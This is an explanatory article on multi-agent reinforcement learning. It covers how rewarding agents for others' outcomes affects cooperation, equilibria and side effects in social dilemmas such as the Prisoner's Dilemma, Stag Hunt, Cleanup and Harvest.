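# Rewarding Learning Agents for Other Agents' Outcomes: Cooperation and Harm Avoidance in Small Multi-Agent Environments

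## Rewards, social dilemmas and side effects

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Helping or hurting other agents affects what it learns only if doing so changes its own reward.

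A series of experiments adds a term to an agent's reward that depends on how other agents fare. Researchers run these experiments in small simulated worlds, often grids of a few hundred cells, to test whether agents with the extra term cooperate where selfish learners fail to, and whether they stop doing damage while pursuing their own goals.

### Agents, policies and games

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, set out in five parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later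 ones counting for less:

return = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action and corrects it after each step:

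Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate of the return and its previous one. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when the rewards that followed it were higher than expected. Under either method, changing r changes the behaviour that the same algorithm learns.

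A Markov game extends the model to several agents. The agents act at the same time, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent receives its own reward. The agents form a team if their rewards are identical, while one agent's gain is another's loss if the rewards sum to zero. Mixed-motive games fall between these extremes, because agents can gain both by working together and by taking advantage of one another. The usual standard for such games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

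If the co-players, the other agents in the environment, follow fixed policies, the learner can treat them as part of the environment and faces an ordinary Markov decision process. If they are learning too, each agent's environment changes as the others' policies change, and the proof that Q-learning finds the best policy does not apply. The literature on agents that take account of others contains experiments of both kinds, and a result from one kind may not hold for the other.

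### Adding a term for others

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, write an agent's modified reward as its own reward plus a social term. In slightly simplified notation:

u_i = r_i + F_i(outcomes of others)

The own reward, r_i, is what agent i gets from the environment for its own results. F_i is the consideration term, and the learning algorithm maximises u_i. The care weight, w, sets how much the consideration term counts. At w = 0 the agent is an ordinary selfish learner.

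The simplest consideration term is the sum or average of the other agents' rewards, so the agent gains when they gain. Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, expresses the balance between the agent's own outcome and the others' as an angle. At 0 degrees only the agent's own outcome counts, and at 45 degrees its own outcome and the others' average count equally. Inequity aversion lowers an agent's reward when it is ahead of others, behind them, or both. Another approach rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state from which others can still do well, as measured by their value functions.

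These terms can lead an agent to opposite actions. Suppose an agent with a reward of 5 can raise a co-player's reward from 10 to 12 without reducing its own. An agent that adds others' rewards to its own benefits from doing this, while an agent penalized for being behind loses, because the gap widens. The terms also differ in timing. If an agent locks a door that a co-player will need later, a term based on the co-player's value function drops immediately, while a term based on rewards already received does not change until the co-player fails to get through.

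Another route leads to nearly the same formula. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let agents commit in advance to exchange fixed shares of their rewards. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of what it earns and splits the rest equally among its co-players:

R′_i = s R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' R_j)

Dividing this by s doesn't change the agent's preferences, and gives the agent's own reward plus each other agent's reward multiplied by a care weight of (1 − s)/(s(n − 1)). When s = 1/n, the care weight is 1 and every agent maximises the same total reward.

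One reason not to set every care weight to 1 and have the agents work as a team is that learning gets harder. Du and colleagues explain that a single shared reward does not show whose action earned it, so an agent that did nothing useful receives the same signal as the one that did the work. This is a problem of credit assignment, working out which earlier action caused a later reward, and one known result is a "lazy" agent that contributes nothing. A smaller care weight ties more of the signal to the agent's own actions, which is a reason to ask how small the weight can be.

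### How much weight the Prisoner's Dilemma needs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent earns a higher reward by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish agents both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

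Now give each agent the modified reward u_i = r_i + w r_j, where r_j is the other's payoff. The agent's modified reward becomes:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 + w |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 3 + 3w exceeds 5, or w is above 2/3. It is better against a defector when 5w exceeds 1 + w, or w is above just 1/4. Each threshold is the agent's gain from defecting divided by the harm to the other agent. Defecting against a cooperator gains the agent 2 and lowers the other's reward by 3, while the figures against a defector are 1 and 4.

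When w is below 1/4, defection is better whatever the co-player does, so the extra term doesn't change the agent's choice. When w is above 2/3, cooperation is better whatever the co-player does. In between, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. At w = 1/2, for example, an agent facing a cooperator gets a reward of 5 by defecting and 4.5 by cooperating, while an agent facing a defector gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. So even when both agents have the same moderate concern for each other, the stable pairings are those in which one cooperates and the other exploits it, with payoffs of 0 and 5. There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random, each cooperating with probability 2/3. If an agent with a weight above 1/4 faces a partner with a weight of zero, the partner defects, the agent still cooperates, and the agent's own payoff is 0.

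The middle range depends on the payoffs. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, whatever the other does, so both thresholds are 1/3 and there is no middle range. Because changing one payoff can remove a whole pattern of behaviour, an experiment's results for a single set of payoffs may not hold for others.

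The literature has two names for the upper threshold, the altruism level and the self-interest level. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) describes altruistic games, in which an agent's payoff is (1 − α) times its own plus α times everyone's total. For two players this is r_i + α r_j. The altruism level of a game is the smallest α at which some equilibrium without randomised choices is also best for the group. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 2/3. Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep while exchanging the rest still makes cooperation preferable. A care weight of 2/3 corresponds to keeping 60 per cent.

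### Potential-based shaping

Experimenters were adding extra terms to rewards, usually to speed up learning, long before anyone used such terms to represent other agents' interests. An agent that receives reward only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find it by chance, so the designer adds small rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. But the agent may learn to collect the small rewards instead of completing the task, for instance by circling repeatedly through the same rewarding spot.

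Potential-based shaping removes the danger. The designer gives every state a score Φ(s), the potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, these extra rewards cancel except for −Φ(s_0), the negative of the starting state's potential. This is because the γΦ(s′) added at one step is, after discounting, subtracted at the next. The remaining term changes the return of every policy from that starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Andrew Ng and two colleagues proved this for a single agent in 1999.

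*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to many agents. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, shaping shifts the return of each of an agent's possible policies by the same constant, so its best response does not change. This is true for every agent, whether one or all of them receive shaping, so the game's Nash equilibria stay the same.

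Devlin and Kudenko tested whether potential-based shaping changes which equilibrium agents reach, using two Q-learning agents in a small coordination game. One agent's first move leads either to a safe branch worth 9 or to a state where both agents receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Over 100 runs, agents without shaping settled on the best outcome 72 per cent of the time. Agents always reached it when the potentials favoured coordination and never when they favoured a mismatch. In the latter case, the agents learned to take the safe branch, which is also an equilibrium of the game, rather than to mismatch. A last pair of agents received bonuses that were not based on potentials, of 10 for entering the coordination state and 30 for mismatching in it. This made a mismatch worth 30 overall (10 + 30 − 10) and a match worth 20, and the agents learned to mismatch.

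A consideration term is one of those plain bonuses. Summed over an episode, w r_j equals w times the co-player's return, which depends on what both agents do and so does not cancel. This is intended, because the term is meant to change the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a weight above 2/3 makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. Many authors, including Xu and colleagues when they survey earlier work on fairness, also call this reward shaping, but in a wider sense that carries no guarantee about equilibria.

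In the coordination experiment, the jump from 72 to 100 per cent happened without any change in the equilibria. When agents with a consideration term cooperate more than selfish ones in later results, the term may have changed what is in their interest, or it may have steered their exploration towards an outcome that was already stable. A rise in cooperation alone is not enough to distinguish these effects.

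### Dilemmas that unfold over time

The Prisoner's Dilemma reduces cooperation to one choice. Leibo and colleagues object that in real dilemmas cooperation extends over time, comes in degrees, and is a property of a whole policy. They kept the logic of matrix games but moved it into Markov games. In a two-player matrix game, each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and players have at least one reason to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S), both of which are present in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

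To apply the test to a Markov game, the experimenter sorts policies into cooperative and defecting ones by some measured behaviour, lets them play each other from a given starting state, and enters their long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. If the table satisfies the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma, which roughly means that the policies that are best for each agent individually leave all of them worse off than a cooperative joint policy would. In the Gathering game, for example, two learning agents pick apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. Firing earns no reward in itself, so the firing rate distinguishes aggressive policies from peaceful ones.

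Leibo and colleagues found that Gathering and a hunting game called Wolfpack both yield the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a factor that encouraged cooperation in one discouraged it in the other. Because the table omits, among other things, how hard each policy is to learn, thresholds such as 1/4 and 2/3 do not transfer to a gridworld even when its payoff table is known.

Much of the later work uses the same few environments. Two come from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), who ran both with five learning agents. Each agent could see only a 15 by 15 window around itself.

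In Cleanup, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Apples grow in a field, and waste builds up in a river on another part of the map. Apple growth slows steadily as waste increases and stops when waste covers 40 per cent of the river. An episode begins just past that point, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river is away from the field while others eat the apples its work has produced. In the seven-agent version that Willis and colleagues used, waste by default builds up faster than a single agent can clear it.

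Harvest has apples but no river. The chance that an apple reappears on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two steps of it: 0.5 per cent per time step with one, 2 per cent with two, 5 per cent with three or more, and zero with none. If the agents eat every apple in a patch, none grow back for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Cooperating in Cleanup means doing work that earns no reward, while cooperating in Harvest means leaving apples uneaten even though any co-player could take them. In both games an agent can fire a fining beam, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the reward of the agent it hits by 50.

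Hughes and colleagues had to show that Harvest and Cleanup are social dilemmas, because neither game is one by definition. They made some agents cooperate in Harvest by stopping them from picking apples in thin patches, and made some free-ride in Cleanup by removing their ability to clean. They then trained the agents and plotted what one more agent would earn by cooperating or by defecting, given how many others cooperate. In both games, the curves had the shape of a social dilemma.

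Escape Room is much smaller. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* to study agents that learn to reward one another. M of the N agents must pull a lever before a door opens, and an agent that goes through the door earns 10. In this original version, an agent loses 1 whenever it changes position, unless it leaves through the open door. The best total is 9 with two agents and one lever-puller, and 8 with three agents and two pullers. Ordinary policy-gradient learners never reached these totals because they stayed where they were or went straight to the closed door. Mohamed and colleagues penalize only pulling the lever, require half the group (rounded up) to pull, and give 10 to everyone at the door, so five agents can reach 17. A selfish group earns 0 in that version but can score below 0 in the original, and scores from the two versions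 are not comparable.

The rule of gain over harm applies here too. Under the 2026 rules, if one of two agents is waiting at the door and the other refuses to pull, the refusal saves that agent 1 but deprives its partner of 10, so a care weight above 1/10 is enough to make it pull. Yet with any weight below 1, each agent would still rather be the one at the door, since being there is worth 10 − w to it, which is more than the −1 + 10w it gets from pulling. As in the middle range of the Prisoner's Dilemma, concern for the other gets one agent to cooperate but doesn't determine which one.

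### Side effects: the same problem with one learner

A side effect is a change to the environment that the agent's task did not call for. It is negative when it leaves others worse off or less able to act. For example, a robot learning to carry parcels across a warehouse might find that the shortest route involves pushing a crate into a doorway that other robots use. It learns to push the crate because its reward depends only on parcels delivered and time taken, not on how its actions affect the other robots.

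As in a social dilemma, one party can gain at others' expense, but here only that party learns. The others follow fixed policies or arrive after the learner has finished, so they neither retaliate nor adapt. This simplifies the mathematics, because questions about equilibria and about who exploits whom do not arise. If a detour reduces the robot's reward by c and blocking the doorway reduces the others' total reward by h, the detour is worthwhile when the care weight exceeds c/h. There is a single threshold because the others' behaviour does not depend on the robot's choice.

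The designer must instead decide what to count. In Cleanup, everyone's interest comes down to apples, which an experimenter can add up. The warehouse robot may not know what the others are trying to do, or who will come through the doorway next week. A penalty on every change would be too broad, since the parcels have to move and some changes help. Consideration terms that value what others will still be able to do are attractive mainly because they can account for a blocked doorway before anyone loses reward because of it.

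In Harvest, agents deplete the patch as a side effect of eating, and this becomes a social dilemma when enough of them do it at once. Willis and colleagues point out that an agent keeps the whole benefit of an apple it picks, while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth. Suppose one careless pick destroys four future apples that the group would have shared equally. In a group of two, the agent that picks loses two of those apples and does better to hold back, but in a group of seven it loses only a little over half an apple and does better to pick. The simulations fit this reasoning. When the researchers trained selfish learners in groups of growing size, groups of two to four kept good results in all five seeds (training runs from different random starting points), but the harvest collapsed with five to seven agents.

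### Counting what the group gets

Researchers usually judge whether a consideration term has worked by the group's collective return, which is the sum of all agents' own rewards over an episode. This sum excludes the consideration terms, so a group cannot raise it merely by placing a higher weight on one another's success.

Collective return does not measure how rewards are distributed among agents. Xu and colleagues give the example of requiring a healthy person to donate a kidney to a stranger, which may well produce the highest total but which most people would still call unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the total is 5 when one agent exploits the other, close to the 6 for mutual cooperation and well above the 2 for mutual defection, even though the exploited agent gets nothing.

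Nash welfare is a geometric mean of the agents' returns. It builds on the product of the returns where collective return uses the sum, and a product collapses when any factor does. For N agents with average returns R_i, Mohamed and colleagues compute it as

Nash welfare = exp( (1/N) × sum of log(1 + R_i + c) ) − 1

where c is a shift that keeps the numbers above zero (any R_i + c that is still negative counts as zero). Take c = 0 and compare a pair of agents with returns of 100 and 0 to a pair with 45 each. Collective return prefers the unequal pair, 100 to 90. Nash welfare gives it 9 and the equal pair 45. A pure measure of equality, such as one minus the Gini coefficient, which Hughes and colleagues also report, would rate a pair with 1 each just as highly as the pair with 45, whereas Nash welfare falls when production falls.

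Collective return and Nash welfare can rank groups differently in practice. In Clean Up with five learning agents, Mohamed and colleagues found the highest collective return, about 1,530 apples, among agents that added the others' average reward to their own. That group had split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, the poorest earned nothing, and Nash welfare was 70 although the average return was about 300. A group of inequity-averse learners collected about 12 per cent fewer apples but shared both the work and the apples almost evenly, and its Nash welfare was 270.

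Both scores depend on how long a period the experimenter averages over. A single episode of Escape Room always leaves the lever-pullers with a negative return, even if the agents take turns, so Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before computing either score.

Nash welfare has its own weakness in that its rankings depend on where zero lies. For example, the formula scores returns of 4 and 4 above returns of 10 and 0, by 4 to 2.3. Adding 100 to every return reverses the order, because 110 and 100 are nearly equal in proportion and the larger total decides the ranking. Adding the same amount to every return never changes how collective return ranks two outcomes for the same group.

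The same sensitivity appears when designers build fairness into the reward. Xu and colleagues take the logarithm of each payoff before adding in the others' payoffs, so that the agents' combined aim becomes Nash welfare instead of the total payoff. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma once the care weight reaches (log T − log R)/(log R − log S). Logarithms need positive numbers, so payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 must first be shifted up. Adding 1 to each gives a threshold of 0.29, well below the 2/3 that plain addition requires, because defection cuts the cooperator's shifted payoff by three quarters and logarithms measure proportional losses. Adding 10 instead raises the threshold to about 0.55.

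## Adding others' rewards in Stag Hunts and mixed populations

In a Stag Hunt, two agents each choose between hunting stag, which succeeds only if both do it, and hunting hare, which either can do alone. Suppose each agent gets 4 from a joint stag hunt, 3 from hunting hare, and 0 from hunting stag alone. An agent whose partner hunts stag has no incentive to hunt hare, since it would get 3 instead of 4. Selfish learners still often settle on hare, because hunting stag is worth the risk only if an agent is fairly sure its partner will do the same.

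Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave learning agents the simplest consideration term, the partner's reward, and asked whether even one such agent could bring a pair to the better outcome. Their prosocial agent maximises

U_i = (1 − α) R_i + α R_j

Dividing by 1 − α turns this into the agent's own reward plus the partner's reward multiplied by a care weight of α/(1 − α). At α = 1/2 the care weight is 1, so both rewards count equally. An agent with a higher α might accept a loss larger than its partner's gain, so Peysakhovich and Lerer used only α = 0 and α = 1/2 in their experiments.

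### The confidence an agent needs

Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that its partner will hunt stag. A selfish agent expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so it hunts stag only if p is above 0.75. An agent that maximises the sum of the two rewards compares these totals instead:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
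| Agent hunts hare | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

Stag is now worth 8p + 3(1 − p) and hare 3p + 6(1 − p), so stag is better when p is above 0.375.

The threshold is the loss from a failed hunt divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a successful one. For a selfish agent, the loss is 3 and the gain is 1. Counting the partner's reward in full leaves the loss at 3, because a partner that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the agent does. But it raises the gain to 5, because joining a stag hunter adds 1 to the agent's own reward and 4 to the partner's. With a care weight of w, the threshold is 3/(4 + 4w), so a weight of 1/2 lowers it to 0.5.

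In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains by defecting even when it is certain its partner will cooperate, so it cooperates only if the consideration term outweighs that gain. In a Stag Hunt, even a selfish agent hunts stag once it is confident enough that its partner will too, and the consideration term lowers the confidence it needs.

With these payoffs, the term does not remove the bad equilibrium. If two agents with a care weight of 1 both hunt hare, their total is 6, and either of them would cut it to 3 by switching to stag alone. Hunting hare together remains an equilibrium at every finite weight, because switching to stag alone does not help a partner that is hunting hare. So when prosocial agents hunt stag together more often in this game, it is because the term changes which of two already stable outcomes they learn. Devlin and Kudenko's shaped agents improved in the same way.

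### When only one agent is prosocial

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove their result for every two-player game with h > c ≥ m > g. Here h is the payoff from a joint stag hunt and g the payoff from hunting stag alone. Hare pays c if the partner hunts stag and m if both hunt hare. An agent prefers stag when p exceeds

p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

which falls as α rises. In their model, each agent starts with a belief about its partner, chooses the best response to that belief, and then shifts it towards whatever the partner did. Two agents that both start above their thresholds hunt stag and become surer of each other, while two that start below theirs end up with hare.

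Suppose that, in the game above, each agent initially believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will hunt stag. A selfish agent needs that chance to be 75 per cent before it will hunt stag, so two selfish agents both hunt hare, and each becomes less confident that the other will hunt stag. If one of them instead maximises the sum of both agents' rewards, its threshold falls to 37.5 per cent. It hunts stag while its selfish partner hunts hare, so its own belief falls and its partner's rises. If both beliefs change at the same rate, the partner's reaches 75 per cent first, because it has to rise only 15 points, while the prosocial agent's would have to fall 22.5 to reach its threshold. From then on both hunt stag. Had they started at 50 per cent, the prosocial agent would have switched to hare before its partner switched to stag. Making one agent prosocial therefore enlarges the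 set of starting beliefs that lead both agents to hunt stag, but some still lead both to hunt hare.

The theorem also guarantees that at α = (m − g)/(c − g), a single agent will hunt stag whatever it expects its partner to do, which leads any learning partner to hunt stag too. In the most familiar version of the game, hunting hare always gives the same reward, so c equals m and the required α is 1. Only an agent that ignores its own reward would meet that condition.

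A designer who controls one agent and wants it to earn as much as possible may still want to make it prosocial, since the agent earns 4 instead of 3 if the pair ends up hunting stag. Peysakhovich and Lerer say the partner must be able to learn, because a prosocial agent paired with one that always hunts hare does worse than a selfish agent would. They also say the game must be a Stag Hunt, since in a Prisoner's Dilemma a selfish partner can exploit the prosocial agent.

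### Stag Hunts with more agents and on grids

Peysakhovich and Lerer then ran simulations in which every agent learned by a policy-gradient method. They first used a matrix game that gave a reward of 2 for hunting stag together and 1 for hunting hare, and varied the penalty for hunting stag alone. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed that the agents would hunt stag together.

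Results were less uniform in groups of five. In a star network, one central agent plays with four others that have no other partners. Making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted stag. When every agent played with every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a weak-link game, each agent chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiple was high, probably because an agent that raises its effort above the group's minimum changes nobody else's reward, so the consideration term gives it no reason to raise its effort before the others do.

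Three further games took place on a 5 by 5 grid with two learning agents that saw the board as pixels.

- In Markov Stag Hunt, plants are worth 1 to the agent that picks them, and a stag is worth 5 to each agent if both step on it together. An agent that steps on the stag alone pays a penalty. The stag moves towards the nearest agent.
- In Harvest, which is not the apple game of the same name, a young plant pays 1 to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant pays 2 to both agents, whichever of them picks it.
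- In Escalation, the agents earn 1 each for every marked square they step onto together. If one breaks off, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak.

A version of the Atari game Pong followed the rules of Escalation. Across all four games, higher risk reduced coordination and prosocial rewards increased it. A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but did little in Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference to what agents experience while they still act at random. In Harvest, a randomly moving agent often picks a mature plant by accident, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In Markov Stag Hunt, the agent that the stag is chasing usually collides with it while its partner is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. Two prosocial agents did better because each had a reason to spare the other the penalty.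 In a variant where the stag ran away, agents never learned to hunt it even at moderate penalties, since they almost never caught it together by chance. A threshold such as 0.375 is therefore a poor guide to a grid game, because an agent must catch the stag with its partner by chance before it can estimate the value of hunting together.

### Social value orientation as a target

The experiments so far gave every prosocial agent the same degree of concern. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens when agents in one population differ in theirs. Their version of social value orientation starts from the reward angle, which describes how reward is split between agent i and the rest of its group:

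θ(R) = atan( r̄_−i / r_i )

Here r_i is the agent's own reward and r̄_−i is the average reward of the other group members. The agent has a target angle, θ^SVO, and maximises

U_i = r_i − w · |θ^SVO − θ(R)|

The consideration term penalizes missing the target, and w is its care weight. Because w multiplies an angle, its values cannot be compared with weights on a co-player's reward.

The formula uses an angle that depends only on the proportion between the agent's reward and its co-players' average, rather than simply adding others' rewards. Rewards of 1 each and 100 each therefore both give 45 degrees. If an agent and its co-players each receive 2, the angle rises from 45 to about 63 degrees whether the others' average doubles to 4 or the agent's own reward halves to 1. Only the r_i at the front of the formula makes the agent prefer helping others to reducing its own reward. As written, the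 formula also penalises an agent with a target of 0 degrees whenever its co-players earn anything, whereas an ordinary selfish learner's objective ignores their rewards.

McKee and colleagues used Cleanup and a variant of Harvest called HarvestPatch, in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies permanently when an agent eats the last apple in it. The researchers trained populations of 30 learning agents and drew five for each episode. In 12 populations per game, all agents had the same target of 0, 45 or 90 degrees, with four populations for each target. In another 80 populations per game, the agents' targets varied around a mean of 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, with standard deviations between 5.6 and 11.3 degrees. The care weight was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup.

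The table gives average collective return before the slash and equality after it. Equality is 1 when every agent received the same amount and 0 when one agent received everything.

| Targets in the population | Mean target | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0° | 588 / 0.90 | −10 / 0.16 |
| Identical | 45° | 666 / 0.97 | 1 / 0.54 |
| Identical | 90° | 1,553 / 0.29 | 564 / 0.41 |
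| Varied | 15° | 553 / 0.90 | 0 / 0.34 |
| Varied | 30° | 659 / 0.94 | 2 / 0.40 |
| Varied | 45° | 764 / 0.95 | 6 / 0.38 |
| Varied | 60° | 861 / 0.91 | 319 / 0.64 |
| Varied | 75° | 1,168 / 0.76 | 1,939 / 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists, at 90 degrees, produced a great deal but shared it very unequally. Each agent aimed for the others to get all the reward, but some agents had to eat the apples for there to be any. Most agents specialised in supporting the group, and a few specialised in eating. Populations with varied targets around 75 degrees were more equal in both games, and in Cleanup they also produced more than three times as much. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) proposes a reward that combines a concern for fairness with a weighted sum of the agent's own and others' rewards.

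McKee and colleagues also examined one successful population in each game, with a mean target of 75 degrees. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets ate fewer last apples and kept further away from others, which spread the harvesting over more patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more pollution and more often left for the river while there were still apples to eat. All of these relationships were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.016). The targets thus shaped the agents' behavior, though overall the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

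### What the diversity result rests on

McKee and colleagues compared the two kinds of population by the median agent's return, which stays low if a few agents take everything. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in populations with varied targets and 15.8 in populations with identical targets. In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2. They interpreted the higher returns as a sign that diverse populations train more general policies. But the agents earned these returns only with members of their own population. Groups changed from episode to episode, so each policy had to cope with different mixtures of these familiar agents.

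The comparison also confounds the spread of the targets with their average. The populations with identical targets had targets of 0, 45 or 90 degrees, while those with varied targets had means from 15 to 75. The only mean they share is 45 degrees. At that mean, both kinds of population failed in Cleanup, with collective returns of 6 and 1. In HarvestPatch, populations with varied targets collected about 100 more apples, but their returns had a standard deviation of 236. The impressive results come from populations with a mean of 75 degrees, and no population with identical targets was tested at that value. Such a population might have done equally well, if a target of 75 degrees is high enough to make agents clean the river and low enough to let them eat.

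Comparisons among the varied populations give some independent evidence. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread was associated with a higher median return when the mean was also high (interaction p = 0.03). In Cleanup, where diversity appeared to help most, the same test found no significant effect (p = 0.30). The experiments show convincingly that a population of pure altruists divides into workers and eaters, but the evidence that diversity itself prevents this is much weaker. A few more training runs with every agent at 75 degrees would have tested that claim directly.

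### Meeting new co-players

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did test agents with strangers. They used a simpler reward, a weighted sum of the agent's own reward and the others' average, with the weights set by the angle. Their two-player games are small worlds based on Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they interact, and the tokens an agent holds determine how it plays. In Chicken, each agent does best by choosing the opposite of the other's action.

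In the first stage, four agents with angles of −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees trained together. They learned clearly different policies in all three games, and agents with larger angles collected a larger share of cooperative tokens. Four selfish agents trained the same way behaved much alike. The pattern was the same in Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game in which some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them and others reward the group. These results come from three training runs per game.

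In the second stage, the researchers froze these agents and trained one new selfish learner against them, so there was now a single learner among co-players with fixed policies. They then tested it with co-players it had never met. Scores run from 0 for the worst agent in a test to 1 for the best, averaged over tests:

| Game | Learner trained with diverse agents | Learner trained with selfish agents |
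|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Training with diverse agents gave a small advantage in the Stag Hunt and a disadvantage in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Externality Mushrooms, the two learners scored almost the same, and both fell below the 0.660 scored by an agent that had trained among selfish agents in the first stage.

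The learners' behavior explains part of this. In the Stag Hunt, the selfish agents had all learned to defect, so a learner that trained with them learned to defect against everyone. A learner that trained with both cooperators and defectors learned to match its partner, which works well with a cooperative stranger. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response to both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. None of the frozen agents made its cooperation depend on its partner's, so the learner always defected and did badly against test partners that reciprocate. Diverse training partners are useful only if they have different best responses, and varying how much the agents weigh others' rewards does not ensure that.

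### The least care weight that resolves a dilemma

The smallest care weight a designer needs for cooperation depends on whether cooperation only has to be stable once agents have reached it or has to be each agent's best choice whatever the others do.

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) use the same stability test as the altruism level, but they add α times all players' total payoff to each player's full own payoff. Because the total includes the player's own payoff, this α corresponds to a care weight of α/(1 + α) on each co-player.

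Their formulas show that the care weight a group needs can rise or fall as the group grows. In an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by c and raises each other agent's by b, the least care weight is c/(b(n − 1)). It falls as the group grows because each act of cooperation benefits more agents. A public goods game multiplies all contributions by k and divides the result equally among the players. The least weight is then (n − k)/(k(n − 1)), which for k = 2 is 0.33 with four players and 0.44 with ten. It rises because each contributor gets back a smaller share of its contribution.

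For a tragedy of the commons in which agents can vary their use of a resource continuously, Apt and Schäfer find that α is infinite, so no care weight below 1 is enough. At the group's best outcome, a very small increase in one agent's use hardly changes the total reward but gives that agent a definite gain. Any agent that puts even slightly more weight on itself than on others will therefore take a little more.

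*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) gives α for two-player dilemmas as 0 if T ≤ R and (T − R)/(2R − T) otherwise. T and R are the same payoffs as in the earlier test for a social dilemma, and S is set to 0. α is 0 for a Stag Hunt because hunting stag together is already stable. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, α is 2, which is consistent with the care weight of 2/3 found earlier.

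Roesch and colleagues also prove that removing the temptation to defect can turn the game into a Stag Hunt, which happens when P is larger than T − R. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, a care weight just above 1/3 makes cooperation the best reply to a cooperator. But cooperating with a defector lowers an agent's own reward by 2 and raises the other's by 2, so it becomes worthwhile only at a weight above 1. Between those weights, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and the agents face the same problem of trust as the stag hunters.

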